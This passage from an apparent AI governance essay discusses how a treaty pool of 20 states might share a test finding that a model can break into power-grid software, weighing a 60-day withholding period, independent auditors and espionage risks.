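The test shows that the model can break into software that controls power grids. The company is based in C, and C's government doesn't want the other 19 members to see how. It argues that one of them might use or leak the method. The recipients reply that they pay into the pool and that their grids are at risk too.

Both arguments are reasonable. The treaty could require that every member be told immediately which systems are at risk, how serious the danger is and how to reduce it. It could also let C ask to withhold the technical details for up to 60 days while companies fix the software. Independent auditors with access to the full results would decide on the request. The AI Futures Project proposes a similar role for auditors when safety researchers want to leave something out of a publication.

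During those 60 days, some governments would know more about the weakness than others. C's government would probably know the most, since the company is there, and could use the method against a member still waiting for the details. A shorter delay reduces this danger but gives engineers less time for repairs, which can be slow in countries with old equipment and few specialists.

The auditors would also hold the most dangerous findings about many companies' models, which would make them an obvious target for spies. Scher and colleagues accept that checking compliance with their own treaty could leak sensitive information. The pool could reduce the risk by keeping the details at the testing site and having auditors read them there. But if the site were in A, the auditors would need A's permission to enter, and A's government might be able to read the results before the auditors did.
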